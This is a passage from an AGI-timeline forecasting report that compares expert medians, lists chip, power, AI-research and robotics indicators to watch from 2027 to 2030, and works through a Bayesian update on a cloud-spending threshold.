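A median of October 2032 implies a slightly better than even chance by the end of 2033. The scenarios give office AGI only a 30% chance, but outperforming strong professionals in every office job is much harder than passing four tests once. The Institute's experts are more cautious. Their median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is below 50%, and their chance by 2033 is lower still. The scenario figure probably falls between the two groups' forecasts, but this isn't independent support for it, because whoever chose the illustrative numbers had already seen both forecasts.

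None of these figures covers what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were forecasting. Even yearly doubling would give only about 7 million humanoids in 2033, far short of their 40 million new robots a year, so the chance of meeting their definition by then is close to zero, whatever happens to chips.

### Signs to watch from 2027 to 2030

The thresholds below are judgments based on the central forecasts for chips, power and robots. A result between the two thresholds should change the forecast only slightly.

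| Sign | Starting point | Raise the forecast if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computing power sold | 2.5 times | At least 2 times in 2029 | Below 1.5 times in 2028 |
| Capital spending by big cloud companies | $777 billion expected in 2026 | At least $1.7 trillion in 2028 | Below $1.2 trillion in 2028 |
| TSMC's capital spending | $60–64 billion in 2026 | At least $90 billion in 2027 | Below $75 billion in 2027 |
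| Electricity capacity for AI | About 45 GW in September 2026 | At least 140 GW at the end of 2028 | Below 90 GW at the end of 2028 |
| Software tasks AI does with 80% reliability | Month-long tasks expected in 2029 | A month long by the end of 2028 | Under a week long at the end of 2030 |
| AI agents speeding up NanoGPT training | Nearly stop improving after a few thousand dollars | Keep pace with people at $100,000 a run | Still stall early in 2029 |
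| Robots' success at short tasks after one demonstration | 59% in a company's own test | 95% in unfamiliar homes, tested by outsiders, by 2029 | Below 80% in such a test at the end of 2030 |
| Share of new humanoids doing real work | About 10% in 2025 | At least 40% in 2029 | Below 20% in 2030 |

A forecaster should decide in advance how far each sign would move the forecast. Take the spending threshold for 2028. Suppose there is a 90% chance that spending reaches $1.7 trillion if compute growth is going to continue, 50% if it is going to slow and 5% if it is going to break. Bayes' rule multiplies each by the scenario's starting probability:

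- continues: 20% × 90% = 18%
- slows: 60% × 50% = 30%
- breaks: 20% × 5% = 1%

These three numbers add up to 49%. Dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of 37%, 61% and 2%. The chance of office AGI by the end of 2033 then rises from 30% to 37%. If spending misses the threshold, the same method lowers the chance from 30% to 24%.

The first three signs all depend on investors' confidence, so they will probably move together. A forecaster who applied Bayes' rule to each as though they were independent would count one boom three times. It is safer to update on whichever arrives first and adjust only slightly for the others. The research and robot signs are more informative because they come from different sources, and the research signs bear directly on the assumption that changed the office forecast most.
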